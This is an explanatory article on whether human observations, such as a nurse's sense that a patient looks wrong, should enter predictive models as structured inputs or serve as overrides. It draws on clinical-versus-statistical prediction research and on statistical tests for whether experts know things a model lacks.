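# Recording human observations as model inputs instead of letting people override the model

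## What it means to record human observations as model inputs

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as a patient's decline or a borrower's default, from recorded data. People who deal with a case in person often notice things that those data leave out. An organisation can let them act on what they notice by deciding to replace the model's prediction or recommendation in that case, which is an *override*. Or it can have them record the observation as a rating, a yes/no answer, a number or a flag, which the model uses as one of its variables. An observation recorded in such a fixed form is a *structured input*.

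Suppose a model uses a hospital patient's vital signs and laboratory results to compute a 10% risk that the patient will deteriorate within a day. The nurse at the bedside thinks the patient looks wrong. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) collects the cues that make nurses uneasy, including a patient who "does not look or seem right" and a certain look in the eyes. The hospital can do at least three things with the nurse's impression.

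The hospital can let the nurse overrule the score and call for help. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which NHS England endorses for adult patients, awards points for six measurements such as pulse and breathing rate, plus two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Under its recommendations, a professional who is worried about a patient may escalate care whatever the total. This rule covers only escalation, so it does not permit staff to ignore a high score because the patient looks well. An override gets the patient seen, but the 10% does not change, and unless someone writes down the reason, the hospital cannot find out later how often patients with that look got worse.

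Someone could also ask the nurse for a percentage and average the two opinions. If the nurse's figure is 40%, the average is 25%, but it is hard to say what that 25% means. If the nurse read the chart correctly and then adjusted for the patient's appearance, 40% is already the right answer, and averaging only dilutes the new information. If the nurse saw nothing beyond the chart and misread it, the 40% deserves no weight. A fixed average treats both cases alike. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people do much the same mentally, giving the algorithm a constant weight whether or not they know something valuable that it lacks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse an opposite error, in which people treat a model's output as independent of their own knowledge when both rest on shared evidence,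 and so count that evidence twice. A nurse already worried by a fast pulse makes this mistake by becoming more worried when a model using the same pulse gives a high risk.

The remaining option is to add a box to the observation chart, "patient looks wrong: yes/no", and use the answer as a variable alongside pulse and sodium. How far a "yes" moves the 10% then depends on how often earlier patients with similar measurements deteriorated when a nurse had ticked the box, compared with when nobody had. The nurse does not have to turn an impression into a probability or guess what the model has already taken into account. NEWS 2 has a similar item, new confusion, which scores three points. A member of staff has to notice it, sometimes in a patient who still answers questions coherently.

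In some hospitals a nurse's worry is enough by itself to summon the emergency team, while in others it is one item in a total score. Douw and colleagues point out that using a total makes an early call harder, because the patient's vital signs must be getting worse as well. A hospital that records worry as a model input therefore still has to decide whether to keep the override, so that nurses can call the team because of worry alone.

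### Private information and skill

*Private information* is something a person knows about a case that bears on the outcome and is not in the model's data. What counts as private therefore depends on the model. A patient's grey colour, seen only by the nurse, is private information until the nurse enters it in a field that the model uses. Usage varies. Amin and colleagues, for instance, apply the phrase to everything the human observes, including what the AI system also knows, and measure the overlap separately.

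A person can outperform a model without having any information the model lacks. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has drifted down over six hours while the pulse has crept up, and a nurse recognises the pattern as bleeding. The model has both series in its data but uses them poorly. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call this *capability asymmetry*, a difference in how well two parties process information, and distinguish it from *information asymmetry*, a difference in the information they have. They ran an experiment on each. To study information asymmetry, they had people estimate house prices with advice from a model that used tabular data, and also gave the people a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. To study capability asymmetry, they used image classification, where people and the model differed in how well they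 could interpret an image.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the nurse is just better at reading trends, the hospital should build a model that handles trends, since adding a new box to the chart would be an indirect way to compensate for a weak model. But if the nurse can see something the database doesn't record, refitting the model on the existing data won't recover it.

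Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) observe in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* that an expert who improves on a model may have information outside its data, may be using a decision rule that the available class of models cannot express, or both. These explanations are easy to confuse from the outside, but the paper describes a case where they can be told apart. Emergency physicians use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which has nine inputs, to judge how dangerous a patient's gastrointestinal bleeding is. If two patients match on all nine, any formula that uses only those inputs must give them the same risk. A physician who can reliably tell which of the two will do badly must therefore be using information outside the nine inputs.

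Overall accuracy does not show whether an expert has information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who observes both X and U when the algorithm has only X. The expert may use X so poorly that they predict far worse than the algorithm, but their predictions will still contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

What the design needs to know about is *incremental value*, the improvement in prediction that comes from adding an input to a model that already uses all other available data. Amin and colleagues supply a convenient notation. Let v(S) be the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using information S, compared with the best decision made on no information. Write A for what the model has and H for what the person knows. The person's contribution is then

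v(A, H) − v(A).

They define the reverse difference, v(A, H) − v(H), because they ask what an AI system adds to a human. The value the nurse adds to the model, v(A, H) − v(A), is zero if H merely repeats A, however good the nurse may be when working alone. It can also be larger than v(H), the value of the nurse's knowledge by itself. Their medical example is a very rare disease that doctors treat only above some threshold of confidence, and neither the clinician's bedside observations nor the AI system's analysis is enough to reach that threshold alone. Something similar can happen on the ward. A 10% risk may be too low to send for the team, and a patient looking odd, with no chart to hand, may not be reason enough either, but the two together are enough.

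### Collecting information and combining it

The box on the chart splits a task that people normally do in one go into two steps. The nurse collects the observation, and a formula combines it with the other information. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) insist on distinguishing these steps because critics of formulas so often confuse them. *Mechanical combination* means putting information together with a fixed formula or algorithm, regardless of who collected it. *Clinical combination* means putting it together in a person's head, and the term applies to parole boards and admissions committees as much as to doctors.

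Test scores and human observations can each be combined by judgment or by a fixed rule. A psychologist can read a patient's personality test scores and form an impression, which is clinical combination, or enter the scores in a regression equation. Similarly, a social worker's interview notes can be discussed at a case conference, or someone can code them and look up the result in a table. Preferring formulas, which decades of comparisons have largely supported, therefore does not require discarding human observations. Grove and Meehl say that a formula may include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's chart note that a patient is "withdrawn" or "uncooperative".

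Their example goes well beyond observations like a grey complexion. In 1941 Wittman published a scale of 30 variables for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were close to plain fact, such as the duration of the psychosis. Others were highly interpretive, such as a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient's character was more anal than oral. Few psychiatrists would now defend that item, but Grove and Meehl treat the judgement, once made, as a candidate for the formula like any other fact, regardless of its theoretical standing.

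### Hard and soft information

Banking researchers drew a similar distinction while trying to understand why some lending needs a loan officer who knows the borrower, while other loans can be approved on figures alone. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe a continuum from hard to soft information. *Hard information*, such as a payment history, a stock return or last year's sales, is quantitative, easy to store and send, and means the same thing to someone who had no part in gathering it. *Soft information*, such as a loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest, is difficult to summarise completely in a number and depends on the context and on the person who collected it. One person can collect hard information for another to use in a decision, but the collector and the decision-maker are often the same person when the information is soft.

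*Hardening* means converting soft information into a number or code. Credit agencies in nineteenth-century America did this on a large scale. Merchants had been selling on credit to people they knew, but railways and the telegraph brought them customers they had never met. The agencies asked local lawyers, bankers and traders what they knew about a firm and its owner, then reduced the answers to two ratings, one for net worth and one for ability and willingness to repay. A merchant several states away could then decide whether to give credit without speaking to the customer or the informant.

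Recording a judgment as a number does not by itself make it hard information. Liberti and Petersen note that one can score a borrower's honesty from one to five, but the score is hard only if your 3 means the same as mine. The ward's box has this weakness. If one nurse ticks it for any patient who is a bit pale and another only for patients who seem close to collapse, the model receives a single variable with two meanings.

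Recording observations on a form also loses some of their content, and this loss seems unavoidable. The form's designer has to know in advance what is worth asking, but experienced people often learn what mattered only afterwards, when a decision comes up and they recall some detail of a visit. For example, the form will have no box for what a nurse learns when a patient's daughter mentions that he has stopped recognising the dog.

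Perhaps for that reason, organisations sometimes allow both structured inputs and overrides. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016), in *Hardening Soft Information*, studied a large European bank where loan officers fill in a questionnaire about borrower characteristics the bank has chosen beforehand, and the bank converts their answers into a score. If the questionnaire misses something, an officer can submit a proposal to override the rating, with detailed notes, for a unit at headquarters to review.

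### How to tell whether a model has improved

Whether the box makes the ward's model better depends on what one measures. Four measures come up repeatedly in this field.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk will deteriorate. Even then, 10% can be too low for the patients in that group who look wrong to the nurse and slightly too high for the rest. The nurse's observation might help correct both errors.

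Once the hospital has picked a threshold for raising the alarm, *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that set it off, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that do not. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. It defined deterioration as a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. With the alarm set at 5 points, the original NEWS had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a specificity of 94.5%. Raising the threshold to 7 lifted specificity to 98.5% and cut sensitivity to 31.5%.

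Because deterioration is rare, most alerts are false alarms even at a specificity of 94.5%. Out of 10,000 scores in that study, about 600 reached 5 points. About 57 of those 600 came before a deterioration, and roughly as many deteriorations followed scores below the threshold. A nurse's yes/no flag also has a sensitivity and a specificity, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Edelson and colleagues found an AUC of 0.829 for NEWS and 0.895 for eCARTv5, a machine-learning score. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reported lower figures,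 0.766 and 0.834, in its retrospective cohort, so AUCs are comparable only when they come from the same patients and the same method of counting.

The AUC also doesn't depend on whether the percentages are right. If every risk the model produces were halved, the ranking and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but the calibration would be ruined. That would be a serious fault for a hospital that sends a team to anyone above a set percentage.

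### What the design depends on

Asking nurses to fill in the box is worth the trouble only under three conditions. The first is that nurses know something that isn't already in the model's inputs. If "looks wrong" is only a nurse's summary of the pulse and oxygen readings, the box adds nothing, because the model already has those readings.

They must also report it faithfully, even if they are not always accurate. Honest errors do limited harm, because a model fitted to past reports will give a noisy item a small weight. But if nurses learn that ticking the box brings a doctor sooner, and start ticking it for patients who look fine, the model will overestimate those patients' risk. Its weight for the box was fitted when nurses ticked it only for patients who looked unwell to them.

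Finally, the same information must not be available from a source that takes less of the staff's time. Ticking a box takes a nurse a little time on every round. A camera over the bed might detect the grey skin, and a program that reads the nursing notes might find the worry already recorded there.

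## Deciding whether a person or a formula should combine the information

After the nurse ticks the box, a doctor can weigh the tick against the pulse, the sodium and the rest of the chart, or a formula can combine them into a risk. Researchers have compared these two methods since 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess counted each parolee's favourable and unfavourable signs from a list of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

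By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl scored the exception as a win for the clinicians, but that study contained a statistical error and actually showed a tie.

Meehl's argument is compatible with using human observations. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates his book's two main rules for a fair comparison. The person and the formula should work from exactly the same data, and the formula should not owe its success to chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Neither rule restricts where the data come from, so an interviewer's rating of how evasive a candidate seems can go into the formula. The paper adds that virtually every input to a statistical model involves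 some human perception and coding. For instance, somebody has to decide that a shadow on an X-ray counts as a mass before "mass: yes" can enter any formula.

Jack Sawyer's 1966 review sorts prediction methods by who or what collects the data (people, tests, or both) and by whether a person or a formula combines them. The ward's box belongs in the category where people and instruments both collect the data and a formula combines them. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) draw a consistent lesson from Sawyer's review and later ones that how one combines the data matters more than how one gathers them. People are effective at collecting information but less effective at combining it. On that reading, a formula is the better way to combine even the data that people have collected.

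### Formulas built on human ratings

Wittman's 1941 scale for electroshock patients is an early example. Psychiatric staff rated each patient on 30 items, and Wittman weighted the items by judgement, based on the importance earlier studies had given them. The staff also met before treatment to agree on a prognosis for each patient. The scale was correct for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the staff's prognoses. Over all 343 patients, the scale was correct for about 81% and the staff for about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's figure is, if anything, too high, because a staff meeting also judged the outcomes.

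Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then untreatable, made the comparison more directly. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom died. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease. These are *component ratings*, human ratings of one feature of a case. The pathologists also rated the overall severity shown on each slide, which is a *global judgement*, a single estimate for the whole case. Einhorn developed formulas to predict survival time from the nine component ratings and checked the predictions against actual survival.

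In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports that the correlations between the pathologists' overall severity ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, meaning almost no linear relationship, and some were in the wrong direction. The formulas used only ratings by the same pathologists, yet they had a modest but statistically significant relationship with survival. So the pathologists had noticed information in the slides that helped predict survival, but lost it when they combined what they saw into an overall judgment.

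This comparison is somewhat unfair to the pathologists, because they rated severity while Einhorn fitted the formulas to survival time, and the two may differ. But the pathologists could consider anything on the slide when they gave the overall rating, while the formulas were limited to the nine features.

Kuncel and colleagues' data include a smaller study, by Borman in 1982, that used structured interviews and assessment-centre exercises, in which observers score people on simulated work tasks. An equally weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.39 with later performance in job training, while the assessors' own overall judgement correlated 0.30. The study had only 47 people, so the difference could easily be chance, though it is in the same direction as Einhorn's.

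Some diagnostic software divides the work in the same way. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* describes a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease that researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began developing in 1983. More than 60 diseases can invade a lymph node, and more than 100 visible features help to tell them apart. The pathologist recognises the features, and the program works out which diseases they indicate.

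An impression recorded as a number may still contain no useful information. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1982 study by John Carroll and others of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prognosis under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. None of the ratings predicted who would fail on parole within a year, and the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak. Among parolees convicted of a new offence, the rating of assault potential correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a yes/no item on past heroin use correlated 0.45.

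This study provides limited evidence about structured inputs for two reasons. First, the board granted parole in about 85% of cases and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once, so the follow-up largely excluded the people whom interviewers thought worst. That would lower the correlation even for a good rating. Second, the interviewers' four ratings were forecasts, or close to forecasts, whereas Einhorn's pathologists rated what they could see.

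### The pooled comparisons

Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies that predicted health or human behaviour. Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. The studies contained 617 separate comparisons between human judgement and a mechanical rule. For each study, the analysis took the median difference between the two methods and counted it as a win only if it was big enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the two methods tied in 64, and the human judges won in 8. The 8 had no obvious feature in common. More experience or training did little or nothing to close the judges' gap with the formula.

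The formula was not meaningfully better in 72 of the 136 studies, slightly more than half. The tally supports the narrower claim that a formula seldom does worse. Since a formula is also usually cheaper to run, Grove and Meehl think a tie should count in its favour. This is less obvious for structured inputs, because a formula that needs a nurse's rating still needs a nurse to provide it.

Kuncel and colleagues analyzed 25 samples from 17 studies, all on hiring or university admissions. They let the formula use only information available to the human judges, and they adjusted its results for overfitting. The average correlations with later outcomes were as follows.

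| Outcome | Formula combines | Person combines |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30% of applicants, combining the information by judgement instead of by formula can cut the selection system's contribution to good hires by a quarter. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse.

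Before that correction, people beat the formula in one of the 25 samples, a 1964 study of 38 students. Faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, while the formula's predictions correlated 0.54. The faculty had a measure of earlier achievement that the formula did not use.

### Why formulas combine better

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports figures that can be used to trace where a human judge loses accuracy. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the scores. This *model of the judge* copies the weights that the psychologist usually gives the scores and does not use the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, the typical model's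 correlation with those diagnoses was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist.

An equation from research on human judgement, known as the lens model equation, splits the judge's accuracy r into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best linear formula for the 11 scores, which was 0.46. G is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the model of the judge. It measures how good the judge's usual weights are, and its average was 0.68. Multiplying the two gives 0.31, the accuracy of someone who applies the typical psychologist's weights exactly the same way every time. Real psychologists are less consistent. Rₛ measures how closely their ratings follow their own model. It was 0.77, and multiplying by it lowers the accuracy to 0.24.

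The second half of the equation measures the contribution of anything valid in the judgements that a linear formula misses, such as a telling pattern across several scores. C is the correlation between what remains of the judgements and what remains of the diagnoses once the linear part is removed from each. It averaged 0.08, which adds about 0.05 and, apart from rounding, gives the observed 0.28. Poor weights therefore lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.15, inconsistency lowered it by another 0.07, and insight made up for only part of the loss from inconsistency.

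Goldberg attributes the inconsistency to factors such as boredom, fatigue and distraction. Averaging several people's judgements removes much of it. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average did no better, at 0.33. A hospital might get some of the same benefit by having several nurses rate the same patient, though few wards could afford it.

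Improving the weights requires learning from outcomes, which people often do badly. An admissions officer sees how the accepted students turn out but never finds out how the rejected ones would have done. A prediction can also affect the outcome. In Dawes's example, a waiter who decides that some customers look like poor tippers serves them less attentively and gets a small tip. A regression on complete records can include cases that a person would forget, but it has the same problem with outcomes that nobody recorded or that the prediction changed.

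A formula can predict well without learning its weights from outcomes. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights predicted better than real judges. The 1979 article brings together five tests of this. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put all the variables on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each one, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, and also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome.

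| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
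| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges every time, and they beat the fitted regression in three of the four tasks that allow the comparison. If random weights do about as well as the judge's own, the success of a model of the judge cannot come from any special wisdom in the judge's weights. Dawes and Corrigan write that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". The judge contributes the knowledge of which variables matter and in which direction.

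Adding works because errors in different variables partly cancel. If k variables are on a common scale and have correlations r₁ to rₖ with the outcome, the correlation of their sum with the outcome is

(r₁ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄),

where r̄ is the average correlation among the variables themselves. Suppose a nurse rates three things, each with a correlation of 0.30 with deterioration and 0.20 with each of the others. Their sum has a correlation of 0.90/√4.2, or about 0.44, with no fitting at all. If the three ratings were nearly the same impression under different names, r̄ would be close to 1 and the sum would be hardly better than any one of them.

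The exact weights matter little as long as the signs are right and the variables are not negatively correlated. For two uncorrelated variables X and Y, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But the variables do need to be on a common scale. American graduate applicants had test scores between about 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3 and 4, so the grades would have almost no effect on a sum of the raw numbers. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas in the 136 studies.

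According to Dawes, a regression may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. A ward that introduces six new ratings could therefore start by adding them up and switch to fitted weights once it has seen enough patients, perhaps 120. If the outcome is rare, it would probably need many more, because most patients who stay well add little information.

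Equal weights can also be used when there is no outcome to learn from. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve, and they wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and not harm bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three aims. Because the policymakers could not agree on the weights, Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet with the best total stopped people more effectively than the old one and caused less injury, and the city council adopted it. Most of the gain came from asking the experts to rate the bullets instead of asking them which one to choose, and equal weighting deserves only part of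 the credit. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight.

### Whether the experts had their usual information

Practitioners often object that these studies handicap experts, because psychologists normally meet their patients and doctors examine theirs. The objection is fair for Goldberg's study, in which psychologists saw only 11 test scores for each patient. The study measured how well they combined those scores, and its results don't apply to what they might have noticed by meeting the patients.

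That explanation does not fit the literature as a whole, however. In most of the 136 studies, the human judges had all the information the formula had and more. In none did the formula have everything the judges had and more. In Sarbin's 1943 comparison, for example, college counsellors read new students' test results, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form about matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves before predicting the student's grades. The formula used an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors matched the formula for women but did worse for men, for whom the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

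The experts still did worse than a formula when they chose their own data. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers asked for five financial ratios on each of 60 firms and tried to identify those that would go bankrupt within three years. They averaged 74% correct. Dawes notes that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80%, and only 9 of the officers did better. However, a single ratio that predicts well is easier to find once the outcomes are known. The officers also couldn't visit the firms or talk to their owners, which is how lenders usually get soft information.

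The clearest exceptions are medical studies in which the doctors had seen the patients. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which a critical care doctor who had taken the patients' histories and examined them predicted better than an intensive-care score based on physiology and chronic illness. In another study from the same year, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. Similarly, Blattberg and Hoch found in 1990 that managers making business forecasts had inside information that their models lacked, and recommended giving equal weight to manager and model.

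Interpreting such results depends on which side had more information. A person who has more information than the formula and still loses must be combining it badly, but if that person wins, the cause could be better judgement or just better data. Dawes and colleagues propose coding the extra observations, giving them to the formula and running the comparison again. They expect the formula to then equal or beat the doctors. For these two studies that is still a prediction, and testing it would mean giving the formula the doctors' bedside findings.

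An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula may still know something that the formula lacks. Sarbin's counsellors may have learned something useful in their interviews and then given it too much weight, or given it weight for some students and not for others. Comparing their final predictions with a two-variable formula cannot rule that out. Testing it would require a formula that combined the two variables with a coded record of what the counsellors had noticed. Einhorn's study is valuable because it included a coded record of what its experts observed, and that record proved more useful than their overall judgments.

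Some knowledge will not fit into a formula, such as a rare decisive fact like the broken leg that keeps a regular cinema-goer at home. More often, the difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a "gestalt characteristic", an impression of the whole, can be an input or is already a clinical combination of information, and they find no clear line between the two. For example, a nurse who ticks "looks wrong" may be reporting the look in a patient's eyes, or may already have combined the pulse, the breathing and the family's worries. The formula can use the tick either way, and weights fitted on past cases will allow for any overlap with the pulse and the breathing. But in the second case, the tick still carries the nurse's inconsistency in combining the signs. Asking separately about the eyes, the colour and the breathing can let the formula combine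 them instead.

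## Testing whether people know something the model does not

Before adding the box, a hospital might ask its nurses to predict which patients will deteriorate, then compare their accuracy with the model's. Even if the nurses do worse, they may know something the model does not, like the expert who saw both X and U.

In that example, from *Auditing for Human Expertise*, the outcome Y is the sum of the recorded feature X, the unrecorded factor U and random noise ε₁:

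Y = X + U + ε₁

The algorithm, which has only X, can do no better than predict X. The expert considers only whether X and U are each positive or negative, and adds some noise:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Suppose there is no noise, X is −9, −1, 1 or 9, and U is −1 or 1, with all values equally likely. The algorithm is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The expert is exactly right when X is −1 or 1 and off by 8 otherwise, which gives an average squared error of 32. Yet someone who has both X and the expert's prediction can subtract sign(X) from the prediction to recover U, which the algorithm lacks, and then predict Y perfectly. An expert who ignored U and predicted only sign(X) would have a similar average squared error, 33, but would know nothing that the algorithm lacks.

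Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not requires comparing cases with the same model inputs (X) and checking whether the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcome.

### Swapping decisions between matched patients

Suppose two patients match on every input to a risk score. A physician hospitalises one and sends the other home. The first then needs an emergency procedure, and the second recovers. Swapping the two decisions would have made both wrong. If the physician knew nothing beyond the score's inputs, the opposite decisions would have been just as likely, so over many such pairs, swapping would help about as often as it hurt.

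*Auditing for Human Expertise* turns this idea into a statistical test:

1. Choose a number of separate pairs of cases that are as alike as possible on the model's inputs.
2. Add up the expert's errors over all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads, and add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random. A very small share means that the expert's real predictions fit the outcomes better than chance would explain.

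The analyst doesn't have to model how the expert thinks or choose a rival algorithm. If the pairs match exactly, a positive result applies to every algorithm that uses the same inputs. When exact matches run out, the analyst has to accept near matches, and then the expert may be responding to a small recorded difference within a pair. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but worsens the matches.

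The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated the decision to hospitalise as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the physicians with simple cut-offs on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

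| Who goes into hospital | Share hospitalised | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On accuracy alone, the physicians beat only the most cautious cut-off, but the swapping test gave evidence that they knew something the score did not. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on the score's nine inputs. In 956 of the pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the physician had hospitalised the patient who did badly and sent the other home. Chance would produce such a split less than once in a thousand tries. With only 100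 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which was not quite statistically significant, so a small ward could easily miss a real effect.

This is strong evidence that the physicians had information outside the nine inputs, but it gives little indication of how much that information would improve a model. Physicians hospitalised most patients, so matched patients usually got the same decision, and a yes/no decision is a crude record of what a physician noticed. The test also can't identify what the physicians noticed. One possibility is that some patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score omits them and the patient's record may not mention them, but a physician can ask. If that is the explanation, the hospital needs a field for blood thinners.

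### Groups that a class of models cannot tell apart

Exact matching soon becomes impractical. Even with nine coarse inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 different combinations, most with only a few patients. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart, even if their recorded inputs differ. The class might be a few existing models, all linear formulas, or all small decision trees.

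For a group S, the condition is that every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within S.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within the group, no model's predictions have more than a slight linear relationship with the outcome. When the class contains only a few models, the analyst can group the cases that get the same predictions from all of them. For larger classes, an algorithm keeps correcting a predictor until no model in the class can improve it much among cases with similar predicted values. Each set of such cases forms a group.

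The analyst then fits a simple regression in each group, predicting the outcome Y from the human judgement Ŷ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ and β as the best intercept and slope for the group, the guarantee is

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

for every model f in the class. The regression's squared error is lower than any model's by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from an approximation error of 2α.

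Because the models are nearly useless within the group, none of them can beat predicting the group's average outcome by more than 2α. Compared with predicting that average, a regression on Ŷ reduces squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half its values are 0 and half are 1. The reduction is therefore at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)². If the judgement has no covariance with the outcome, the slope is zero and the method does not use the person's judgement in that group.

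The guarantee holds only if the groups meet the condition and there are enough cases to estimate each regression accurately. With real data, the analyst has to check the improvement on new cases.

### The X-ray case

Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists read the same images, and the majority vote of five others served as the true answer. Over all 500 images, the radiologists did about as well as the models.

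All eight models gave a positive result on 148 of the images, so within that group they had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. On the same images, the three radiologists had sensitivities of 72.6%, 84.0% and 93.4%, and specificities of 47.6%, 42.9% and 19.0% respectively.

Those percentages fit a group of 106 images with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. That makes 41 errors, against 42 for the models, so letting this radiologist overrule the models would have removed only one error. The same answers are more useful as an input. The chance of a collapsed lung was 72% overall, 79% when this radiologist answered yes and 49% when the answer was no. Using those two figures in place of 72% cuts the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. The covariance is about 0.055, so the cut should be at least 0.012 by the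 formula, and it is actually 0.016. The gain would probably be slightly smaller on new images, because this calculation fits and measures the regression on the same 148 images.

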